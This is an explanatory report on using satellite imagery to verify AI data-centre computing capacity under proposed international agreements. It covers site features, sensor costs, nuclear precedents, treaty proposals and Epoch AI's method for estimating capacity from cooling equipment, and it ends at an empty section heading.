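# Verifying AI data-centre computing power from satellites, including idle sites and outdated images

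## What has to be verified and what satellites can see

Satellite verification of AI computing power uses images from orbit to check where AI data centres are, how much computing they could do and whether they are operating. An AI data centre is one or more neighbouring buildings that house chips specialised for AI, together with the equipment that powers and cools them. Most interest in checking these sites remotely comes from proposals for international AI agreements. A state that agreed to limit or report its largest AI projects would want to know whether its rivals were doing the same, and those rivals might not let inspectors in.

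These proposals mostly set their rules on computing power (often shortened to "compute") because the other ingredients of AI are hard to police. Anyone with access to an algorithm or a trained model can copy it, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make chips a practical target. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in a power-hungry cluster. Governments and owners can keep people away from the hardware. Computing power is easy to measure, and only a handful of companies can make the chips.

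A rule then needs a compute threshold, the level of computing above which it applies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that a threshold can be set in total operations (FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic an AI chip performs) or in operations per second (FLOP/s). Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because checking anything less could mean intruding on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware.

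OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, one of the biggest sites, covers 875 acres (about 3.5 km²) and at full size needs roughly as much electricity as the city of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure. For verification, the density of this power use is more useful than the total. A single rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, can hold 72 Nvidia chips and draw more than 100 kW, while racks in data centres that do no AI work commonly draw about 10 kW. Practically all of that electricity turns into heat, and fans alone cannot remove it fast enough. Liquid therefore runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water, which releases it through large cooling machines. These machines have to stand outdoors, which is a large part of why satellites are useful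 for verification.

### Five separate questions

It is easy to slide from "there is a data centre here" to "we know what they are doing". Between the two lie five questions:

1. Does a site exist at this place?
2. Is it an AI data centre?
3. How much computing capacity does it hold?
4. Is it running?
5. What is it computing?

Satellite and aerial images are best at showing whether a data centre exists, though how hard this is depends heavily on whether anyone has reported the site. For a declared site, which its owner or government has reported under an agreement, an analyst only has to compare the image with the declaration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes using satellites and aircraft mainly for such comparisons, to catch major discrepancies without access to the ground, though with less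 precision than an inspection. For an undeclared site, which nobody has reported, someone first has to pick it out from every other large building in the country.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the group's database of large AI data centres, estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and most of those it lists are in the United States. It finds many sites through news reports and other databases before anyone looks at an image.

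Sources disagree on whether satellites can identify AI data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may struggle even to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Epoch AI is more confident, and relies on a combination of outdoor equipment described below. Its test distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories, so the two sources disagree less than they appear to. Distinguishing AI from other computing requires a further inference from power density, judged by the amount of cooling equipment relative to floor area. That inference can also mislead. The bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, shown in Satellite Evolution Group's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational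 activity* (2025), has cooling systems and substations too, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. Images can shorten the list of candidates, but permits or company records may be needed to establish what each site is.

Analysts can only estimate a data centre's capacity. They can count its cooling units to infer how much power it could use, but satellite images don't show the chips inside. It is even harder to tell from ordinary photographs whether a site is running, because a finished data centre looks much the same from month to month, and cars in the car park show only that staff are probably there. Thermal images give more direct evidence of activity.

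The outside of a data centre does not show what the computers inside are doing, because a hall that trains a forbidden model can have the same roof, chillers and substation as one that answers customers' questions. Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data centre to determining its use a "large leap", and treat satellite images as a supplement to chip-level monitoring, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

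### Units of computing and power

Sites contain different generations of chip, so a bare chip count is a poor measure of capacity. The common unit is the H100-equivalent: the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak computing speed. Epoch AI calculates it from speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that it believes most frontier training uses:

H100-equivalents = peak operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

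One H100-equivalent is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, half the 3.958 × 10¹⁵ on Nvidia's data sheet. Nvidia's figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, which doubles the speed but does not apply to most work. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 chips that each reach 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second total 5 × 10²⁰, or about 253,000 H100-equivalents. This total is what the hardware could do at full speed, so it would be the same even if the site had stood idle since the chips arrived.

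IT power is the electrical power that servers and network equipment use, without cooling and other overheads. When the chips are known, Epoch AI multiplies their number by each chip's share of server power, and then by 1.14 for the rest of the IT equipment:

IT power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14

If each chip's share is 1.8 kW, the imaginary site above has an IT power of about 205 MW.

Peak PUE (the letters stand for power usage effectiveness) connects this to what the whole site can draw:

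Peak PUE = total facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The imaginary site would then need about 246 MW if Google ran it and 287 MW if a smaller operator did. Ordinary PUE, which companies report more often, is a ratio of average energy use over a period. It tends to be a little lower than peak PUE because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days.

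Converting megawatts into H100-equivalents requires knowing, or guessing, which chips a data centre contains, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from records of which company owned which chips when the site opened.

### The visible parts of a large site

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists report by a trained imagery analyst, describes what AI data centres look like from above. It covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and its descriptions assume images with pixels no larger than 50 cm.

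The data hall, which holds the racks, is normally the largest building in the picture, with a flat or gently sloping roof that is often white or pale to reflect sunlight. Seeing the hall alone proves very little about the site's computing power.

The cooling machines stand around the building or on its roof. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator that blows outside air over its coils. From above, it looks like a box with a grid of small fans on top; those at Abilene have 24 fans each. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water and has fewer, much larger fans. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Confusing the two can distort a power estimate, because they remove different amounts of heat. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW,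 which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Backup generators, usually diesel, are slim, pale rectangles in regular rows along the sides of the hall. Analysts can tell them from chillers because generators have no fans on top, though exhaust stacks may stick up. Gas turbines that supply a site's main power are bigger. Their cylindrical exhaust stacks look round from overhead, and square air filters stand beside them.

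A substation lowers the voltage of grid power and distributes it. In the United States it is typically an open grey lot filled with steel frames, metal bars and transformers. A switchyard looks similar but generally has no transformers, because it only reroutes power. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and often in China, the substation sits inside its own building, and cables may be the only visible sign of it.

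xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, has nearly all of this in one frame. An image of 19 October 2025 shows a white-roofed hall, three substations, rows of backup generators, 12 gas turbines and, unusually, both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers.

Epoch AI identifies a modern AI data centre by its combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a nearby substation. A warehouse can be as large and as pale, but it has lorries and loading bays around its edges. A factory may well have its own substation or cooling plant, but it would be unusual for it to have all three features, in quantity, crowded around a plain hall.

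The test can be wrong in both directions. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Water-cooled chillers usually sit indoors. Some of the largest new sites have far less backup power than their peak demand, so their rows of generators may be shorter than the hall's size would suggest. A substation next door may belong to someone else.

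The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can pick out even very large data centres without knowing roughly where to look. Epoch AI's discoveries don't really contradict this. It found Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon was building there, and confirmed them by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

Small sites lose their distinguishing marks one after another. Koopmanschap and Barten trace the loss through the cooling equipment:

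- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, a site can justify cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The building needs only about 2,000 m² of floor. Among US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m², just 3% have a cooling tower, so the pairing stands out.
- At 1,000 H100-equivalents, air-cooled chillers are enough, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same ones.
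- At 100 H100-equivalents, everything fits into a 12-metre container with the sort of air conditioning found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

This argument is based on equipment catalogues and building statistics, and it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. An owner who wanted to hide a site could presumably disguise the larger ones too.

### Sensors, resolution and cost

Three kinds of satellite image are used in this field. Optical imagery records reflected sunlight and looks like an ordinary photograph taken from above. It needs daylight and a clear sky, and what it shows depends on the viewing angle. *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025) explains that a building's walls are visible in an image taken from the side but not in one taken from directly overhead.

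Thermal imagery works day and night because it records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, which depends on their temperature. Sharp thermal images have only recently become a commercial product. The British company SatVu launched its HotSat-2 satellite on 30 March 2026 and released the satellite's first pictures, of two refineries and a gas plant, in *First light, real insight* (2026).

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025), an image reseller's price list, gives a price of $3,250 for a 5 by 5 km radar scene at 25 cm resolution. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the methods that researchers have yet to assess for data centres.

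Resolution is the length on the ground that one side of a pixel covers. One of Google's 5.5 m fans in Omaha would be about 18 pixels across at 30 cm resolution, but smaller than a single pixel at 10 m. A hall of 100,000 m² would fill about 1,000 pixels even at 10 m, so coarse images are good enough to track construction.

The revisit interval is the time between a satellite system's chances to image the same place. The wait for a usable image can be longer, because cloud can spoil one pass after another. Customers can order a new image of a chosen place, which is called tasking, or buy an existing one from an archive. Archive images cost less but may show the site as it was months or years ago.

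The table's resolution and revisit figures for optical systems come from the operators: the European Space Agency (ESA, 2015) for Sentinel-2, Airbus for Pléiades and Pléiades Neo, and the American company Vantor. Both figures for HotSat come from *SatVu*, a product page by the reseller UP42. Prices come from that page, SkyFi, and UP42's *Pléiades Neo* and *Flexible and transparent pricing for geospatial teams*.

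| System | Resolution | Revisit interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (optical) | 10 m | 5 days at the equator | Free |
| Pléiades Neo (optical) | 30 cm | Daily | Archive from €18 per km², tasking from €26 |
| Vantor's ten satellites (optical) | 30 cm at best | Up to 15 times a day | About $30 per km² for a new image in this class (SkyFi) |
| Pléiades (optical) | 50 cm | Up to daily | Archive $8 per km², tasking $12 in this class (SkyFi) |
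| HotSat (thermal) | 3.5 m at best | Daily | Archive from €569, tasking from €1,137 per scene of 4.5 by 3.5 km |

Satellites seldom achieve their best resolution and their shortest revisit interval at the same time. HotSat can image its targets daily partly because it views them at up to 45 degrees from vertical. From its altitude of 500 km, a target at 45 degrees is about one and a half times as far away as one straight below, so each pixel is at least 5 m across.

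Imaging one known site is cheap. SkyFi's minimum order for a new image in the sharpest satellite class costs $750 and covers 25 km², several times the area of the Abilene campus. Searching a large region for unknown sites costs far more. One new set of 50 cm images covering Texas, which has an area of about 695,000 km², would cost more than $8 million at SkyFi's list price of $12 per km².

Analysts get around this by watching a wide area with free Sentinel-2 images and ordering a sharper image only where something has changed, a method Krawec calls tipping and cueing. It works best for construction sites, because cleared land and new roofs are visible at 10 m resolution. There are far fewer changes to detect at a data centre that was finished before monitoring began.

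## What proposed agreements ask of satellites

Under most proposed AI agreements, states would use satellites to check declared data centres and to look for undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals that describe their enforcement measures in detail and found satellite surveillance in six. They class it only as a way to find hidden sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a full draft treaty, puts more weight on checking what states declare.

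No state has tried any of these schemes. The studies behind them are theoretical and draw on published research, conversations with experts and the history of nuclear arms control.

### The nuclear precedents

Arms-control negotiators call a state's own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites and radar, its national technical means. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the first US–Soviet arms treaties had no other verification measures, so each side tracked the other's weapons from orbit, presumably with some help from spies. Later treaties also required each side to report the number, type and location of its weapons, and let inspectors visit to check those reports.

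Satellites could do this partly because the treaties made weapons easier to see. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring, for instance by jamming a satellite, and not to hide things from it, for instance by putting nets over mobile missiles. Some treaties also required states to open roofs so that satellites could see certain weapons, or to give different types of missile visibly different features. Promises of this kind seem fairly easy to get. Baker quotes Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of the 2010 New START treaty, recalling non-interference as one of the earliest and easiest points of agreement.

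The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them, uses satellite images to support its inspectors. Countries have to report where their nuclear material is and how their facilities are laid out. The agency compares the reported layout with images and its inspectors' measurements, during and after construction. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) add in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the agency routinely uses images to plan inspections. An image is useful for planning if it helps inspectors decide which building to visit, even if it doesn't prove a violation.

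This system originally concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the rules. Inspectors can now ask to visit nearly any location in a country, but they still rely partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

Baker found no known major failure in the strengthened IAEA system or the strictest US–Russian ones. That is encouraging, but each system faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. These systems also used inspectors and spies alongside satellites, so their success is weak evidence of how well satellites would work alone.

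### What the AI studies assume

The AI studies start from different assumptions, and this explains much of their disagreement about how useful satellites would be.

| Study | Main assumptions | Role of satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A state is actively hiding data centres or training runs | One of ten methods, usable without the other state's permission |
| Scher and Thiergart | Strong political support for an agreement, but well-resourced states that try to cheat | Secondary to tracking chips |
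| Baker and colleagues | Rules cover only large-scale computing, and states are determined to conceal violations | A supplement to six stronger layers of verification |
| The draft treaty | The United States and China lead a coalition and accept monitoring inside their data centres | An independent check on declarations, and a search tool for large sites |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Only technical limits matter; the analysis leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty | A first filter for large hidden sites |

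The six layers in the study by Baker and colleagues are security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each layer, if fully built, should be able to verify compliance on its own. Satellite images do not meet that standard, so the study lists them among several "less robust" additions. The two categories overlap slightly, since intelligence agencies also use satellites.

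Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three layers that use chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them. Satellites already exist, so an agreement that came into force soon would probably rely more on them, and on whistleblowers and spies, than the finished scheme would.

Scher and Thiergart have a more basic objection to relying on satellites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they argue that verifiers should concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for data centres, mainly because of distributed training, in which several data centres train one model together. A state that wanted to use 100,000 H100 chips in secret could spread them over 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Each site would need about 6 MW, which they think is too little to reveal the site. They suppose that distributing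 the work might add 30% to the cost, and point out that a government set on cheating could afford this. The 30% is only illustrative, but the argument would still hold if the figure were considerably higher.

Scher and Thiergart also argue that a search for data centres would mostly find the wrong buildings, because more than 80% of the electricity that data centres used at the time went to work other than AI. They add that chips are easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories matter for their production. They still conclude that an agreement would benefit from monitoring data-centre construction as well as chips.

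The two approaches also depend on each other. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, nobody could fill a secret site with new chips, so states would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. If some new chips escaped the tracking, states would have to keep searching.

### Checking declared sites

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two broad tasks. Satellites contribute almost nothing to the first, which is to confirm that the declared uses of computing follow the rules. For this task, verifiers have to establish that a developer trained its models as it claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties an agreement requires.

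The second task is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses of computing. Verifiers have to account for all the computing at known data centres and make sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A declared site could still run an undeclared job, because "declared" here describes a use of computing, not a building.

Satellite images can be used to check roughly whether a known data centre's declared capacity is plausible. Suppose a government reports a site with 20 MW of IT power, and an image shows enough cooling equipment for 100 MW. The owner may have installed the extra equipment for a future expansion, or the site may hold many more chips than the government reported. The image doesn't show which explanation is right, but other states can use it to ask the government about the extra cooling.

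This works only if the declarations are detailed. In Baker's example, if Russia reported only its total number of long-range missiles, other states would need to know about many of its bases to show that the total was false. If it reported the number at each base, inspecting one base could be enough. Similarly, a satellite image cannot test a national total of H100-equivalents, but it can at least cast doubt on a figure for a particular building.

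Under the draft treaty, the state under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a formal concern and five days to clarify the matter. If that did not resolve it, the accusing state could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the treaty's Executive Council approved the visit, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, other states could keep the site under surveillance, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it.

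The council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As drafted, either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. Satellite images would then be among the few kinds of evidence the other country could collect without permission. The draft seems to allow for some of this, because it provides for the two countries to run their own verification efforts and gives both of them everything the treaty's technical body learns.

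Under the proposed agreement, states would use their existing satellite systems and could choose what to share, much as they do with the IAEA. The agreement does not create an international satellite agency.

### Looking for undeclared sites

The draft treaty would require states to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and everything above 16 within two years. It rates satellites and aircraft as very useful for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents and only somewhat useful at about 1,000, and lists no use for them at 100 or below. These ratings are the drafters' judgements and do not come from tests.

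Satellites would thus help mainly at the start of a two-year search. They would still be useful, because a small number of large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, but this limitation makes them much better suited to some rules than others. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would ban computing clusters above 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Anthony Aguirre would ban those above 10²⁰. If the proposals mean 8-bit operations, those limits are about 5,000 and 50,000 H100-equivalents. Both proposals would also require licences from a much lower level, about 50 and 500 H100-equivalents respectively. Satellites might help to enforce Aguirre's ban, but probably neither of the licensing rules.

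For large sites, the draft treaty suggests looking at electricity supply as well as buildings. A very large data centre normally needs high-voltage transmission lines, which are visible even in publicly available images. An owner could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. It would be easier to hide the chips at a site that already has a good reason to use a lot of power. The drafters therefore suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a secret data centre.

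Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because they think the heat from AI chips is difficult to mask. But they also suggest ways a state could mask it, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. They tested neither the detection method nor the evasion methods, so their study does not show whether infrared images would reveal a data centre that a state was trying to hide.

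Military sites are also a problem because a state might refuse inspections there for reasons unrelated to AI, and a large base can have a good deal of security and power equipment even without a data centre. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend that governments keep AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities.

The draft treaty takes its rules on concealment from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Each state would use its national technical means in line with international law, would not interfere with those of other states, and would not use deliberate concealment measures that impede them. This would make satellite monitoring easier in one respect, because a net put up to hide cooling equipment would itself be a violation, and nobody would have to prove how many chips were underneath.

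It is hard to decide what counts as deliberate concealment. Some chillers and substations are normally indoors, so an owner who roofs over this equipment may be hiding it or following normal building practice. A workable agreement would probably need to list which equipment must stay visible, much like the old rules on opening roofs over missiles.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A large AI data centre resembles a missile silo or a nuclear reactor in that it stays in one place, takes a long time to build and needs a lot of conspicuous equipment. Like a reactor, it has both permitted and forbidden uses. Baker adds some political similarities, in that AI and nuclear agreements both have to restrict companies as well as governments, protect secrets and cope with well-resourced cheats.

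Computing power is much harder to count from orbit than missiles. A missile silo holds one missile, so counting silos gives an upper limit on the number of missiles in them. Data halls hold varying numbers of chips, and their owners can replace the chips with faster ones without changing the building. A data centre is more like a nuclear reactor, because a photograph of a reactor can't show whether plutonium is missing. The IAEA therefore weighs material, seals containers and installs cameras.

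Nuclear activity also leaves physical traces that computing does not. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, inspectors can find particles of nuclear material by wiping surfaces, and seismic sensors can detect a weapons test from far away. If satellites miss a data centre while it is running, later inspectors may find little except the chips and whatever records the owner has kept.

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Its drafters calculate that, with chips running at half their peak speed, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach that total in 1.2 days, and one with 100,000 in under three hours. Even under the treaty's short deadlines, an analyst who waited for a new image, studied it and raised a concern would be too late to stop such a run. Satellites would have to find the site before the run began. They could do this for a large new data centre because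 construction takes so long, but an existing one can change its workload overnight.

Baker defines national technical means as state-owned technologies, which made sense when only governments had good satellites, but anyone can now buy sharp images. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group that used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Commercial images would let countries without spy satellites check an AI agreement for themselves, and states could publish them without exposing their own systems. However, the old promises of non-interference might not protect a private company's satellite. The draft treaty refers to the national technical means at a state's "disposal", which may or may not include images the state has bought.

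Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. But this conclusion is about monitoring mechanisms built into AI chips and checked by inspectors, so it does not support an agreement that relies mainly on satellites. The early US–Soviet treaties could rely mainly on satellites because they limited objects that satellites could count.

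### The legal position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force appears to use satellites to verify AI computing. The eight schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July were all proposals. The drafters of the treaty discussed above wrote in November 2025 that the political will for it did not yet exist.

The non-interference clauses in nuclear treaties do not protect the monitoring of data centres, because they cover only the monitoring of those treaties' own limits on weapons. Some of the treaties have also failed. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force.

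Wasil and colleagues note that remote sensing does not require a formal agreement, so states can photograph each other's data centres without one. But they would then have no official declaration to compare the pictures with, and no right to send inspectors if something looks wrong.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released at the end of September 2026, is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. None of its four commitments concerns the location of data centres or the number of chips in them. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in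 charge of oversight. The auditor's role is the closest to verification, but it covers the company's safeguards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree the Manchester Compact with the other G20 countries during the UK's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's press release *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four "guardrails", one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks of their models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* describes one of Burnham's principles as independent verification of development. Such verification could in theory extend to computing capacity, but the guardrails mention neither data centres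 nor satellites.

More detail may follow soon, because Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek account of reporting by Politico, says that few people know what form the compact will eventually take, and that it would need the approval of both the United States and China.

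## Estimating computing capacity from cooling equipment

To check a declared capacity against a satellite image, an analyst has to estimate capacity from the equipment visible in it. Epoch AI has published a method for doing this, so outsiders can examine it. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a similar model that draws on satellite images, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that the firm sells it to companies and does not make it public.

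Epoch AI first uses a cooling model to estimate IT power in megawatts from the visible chillers and cooling towers. A chip model then converts that power into H100-equivalents, using outside information about which chips the owner has bought.

Cooling equipment is worth measuring because a data centre cannot run for long on more power than its cooling can remove as heat. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), it is also hard to hide, because a large site needs massive chillers to keep billions of dollars' worth of equipment from overheating.

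### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling, because Epoch AI uses different formulas for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each unit. Epoch AI finds images with pixels of 30 cm or less helpful for this, because a chiller's small fans blur together in coarser images.

Epoch AI's inputs also include the diameter of the fans and the floor space each unit takes up. Small errors in measuring fan diameter can cause proportionally larger errors in estimated capacity. If a tower's capacity is proportional to the area its fans cover, which seems a reasonable first guess, then misjudging the diameter of a 5.5 m fan by one 30 cm pixel would change the estimate by about 11%.

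Epoch AI then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a regression formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For an air-cooled chiller, the formula predicts cooling capacity from the number of fans. Epoch AI found strong relationships in the product data, but its written method omits the coefficients, so readers cannot reproduce its estimates from the text alone.

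Two formulas turn the capacity of one unit into the IT power of the whole site:

Total cooling capacity = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units

IT power = total cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

Multiplying IT power by peak PUE then gives the total facility power.

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than the servers, such as power supplies and lights. The cooling therefore has to remove somewhat more than the IT power, but less than the site's total power, because some of that power runs equipment outdoors. Since total cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, the cooling overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE. Epoch AI does not publish a value for the overhead. For a site with 100 MW of cooling and a peak PUE of 1.4, IT power could be anywhere from 71 to 100 MW.

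Epoch AI's usual peak PUE values of 1.2 and 1.4 are informed guesses. Epoch AI cites an industry survey that found an average PUE of 1.44 at data centres of 30 MW or more, and Google's average of 1.09 for 2025. It also expects air-cooled sites to have a higher peak PUE than sites that evaporate water, because air removes heat less efficiently. An error in peak PUE would distort the estimate of facility power but not the estimated number of chips, which depends on IT power.

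### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the cooling model with Google's building in Omaha, which has seven towers with two 5.5 m fans each. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document provides an independent figure. It lists a nominal capacity of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute make one "cooling tower ton", which equals 15,000 British thermal units of heat an hour, or 4,396 W:

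144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

Epoch AI's estimate is about 0.6% lower, which is very close for a calculation that starts from the width of fans in a photograph.

However, the permit gives the flow of water, not the amount of heat removed. Converting flow to heat in the conventional way means assuming that the towers cool the water by 10 °F (5.6 °C). If they cooled the same flow by 15 °F, they would remove about 318 MW. The permit is therefore good evidence that Epoch AI judged the size of the towers correctly, but weaker evidence of how much heat Google expects them to remove.

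The IT power estimate does not match as well. With Google's assumed peak PUE of 1.2, the cooling overhead must be between 1 and 1.2, so 210.5 MW of cooling should correspond to 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Yet the site's database entry, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, lists just 79 MW of IT power for each building. The entry does not explain the difference. Google may have installed much more cooling than its servers need, or Epoch AI may have given more weight to other evidence. Either way, the close match on cooling capacity does not show that the method estimates IT power accurately.

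### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI sometimes knows which chips a site contains because the owner has announced it. When it infers the type from ownership records, it assumes chips go into service about three months after their sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 has Nvidia's B200 chips, and that a Google site running in the first quarter of 2026 has a mixture of Google's own TPU v6e and TPU v7 chips.

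Epoch AI estimated how many chips xAI owns by studying xAI's data centres, so using that number to estimate what those data centres contain would be circular. Epoch AI says it uses only ownership figures that do not depend on its own site estimates.

Once Epoch AI has settled on a chip, it uses two more formulas:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Peak performance = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip

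Dividing peak performance by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the speed of one H100, then gives H100-equivalents.

Chip power is the rated power of one AI chip. Server overhead is the total power of an AI server divided by the power of its AI chips, and it accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the server. IT overhead is a factor of 1.14 that accounts for IT equipment outside the AI servers.

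Suppose that the cooling model has given an IT power of 100 MW, and that the site is full of H100s. Nvidia rates the H100 at 0.7 kW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, citing an Nvidia data sheet, puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each with a share of the server. The server overhead is then about 1.86:

100,000 kW ÷ (0.7 kW × 1.86 × 1.14) ≈ 67,000 chips

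Since these are H100s, the site has 67,000 H100-equivalents.

Now suppose that the same site contains B200 chips in Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the GB200 NVL72. Each chip has a rated power of 1.2 kW and a peak speed of about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second without sparsity. For this rack, Epoch AI's server and IT overheads multiply to 1.74:

100,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 47,900 chips

47,900 × 5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second

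2.4 × 10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 121,000 H100-equivalents

The site holds fewer chips than before but has 1.8 times the computing capacity, and its cooling equipment could look exactly the same. The result also agrees with Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios*, which estimates that a site in Texas has 132 MW of IT power and 160,000 H100-equivalents of B200 chips, or about 121,000 H100-equivalents per 100 MW. Because the Helios figure is also an estimate, the agreement confirms only that the arithmetic above follows Epoch AI's method.

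Google's Omaha campus shows how much the choice of chip can matter over several years. Epoch AI estimates that every building there has 79 MW of power. It estimates the computing capacity of the first, which opened in April 2024, at 40,000 H100-equivalents, and that of the third, which it thinks opened in June 2026, at 111,000. It expects a fifth building to add 401,000 in July 2028, ten times as much as the first for the same power. The table scales these figures to 100 MW.

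| Chips | H100-equivalents per 100 MW of IT power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google's, April 2024 | 51,000 | Epoch AI's estimate for Omaha building 1 |
| Nvidia H100 | 67,000 | Calculation above |
| Nvidia B200 in an NVL72 rack | 121,000 | Calculation above |
| Google's, June 2026 | 141,000 | Epoch AI's estimate for Omaha building 3 |
| Google's, July 2028 | 508,000 | Epoch AI's projection for Omaha building 5 |

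This would be a serious problem for a rule based on computing speed. Anthony Aguirre's proposed ban would apply above roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents, if its limit refers to 8-bit operations. A site with 50 MW of IT power would have about 34,000 H100-equivalents if it used H100s, well below the limit, but about 61,000 if it used B200s, which is above it. Even a perfect measurement of the site's cooling could not show whether its owner had broken the rule.

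The conversion also assumes that the site does AI work. Helios was a cryptocurrency mine before it became an AI data centre, and chips that can only mine bitcoin would add no H100-equivalents, however much power they used.

### How accurate the power estimates are

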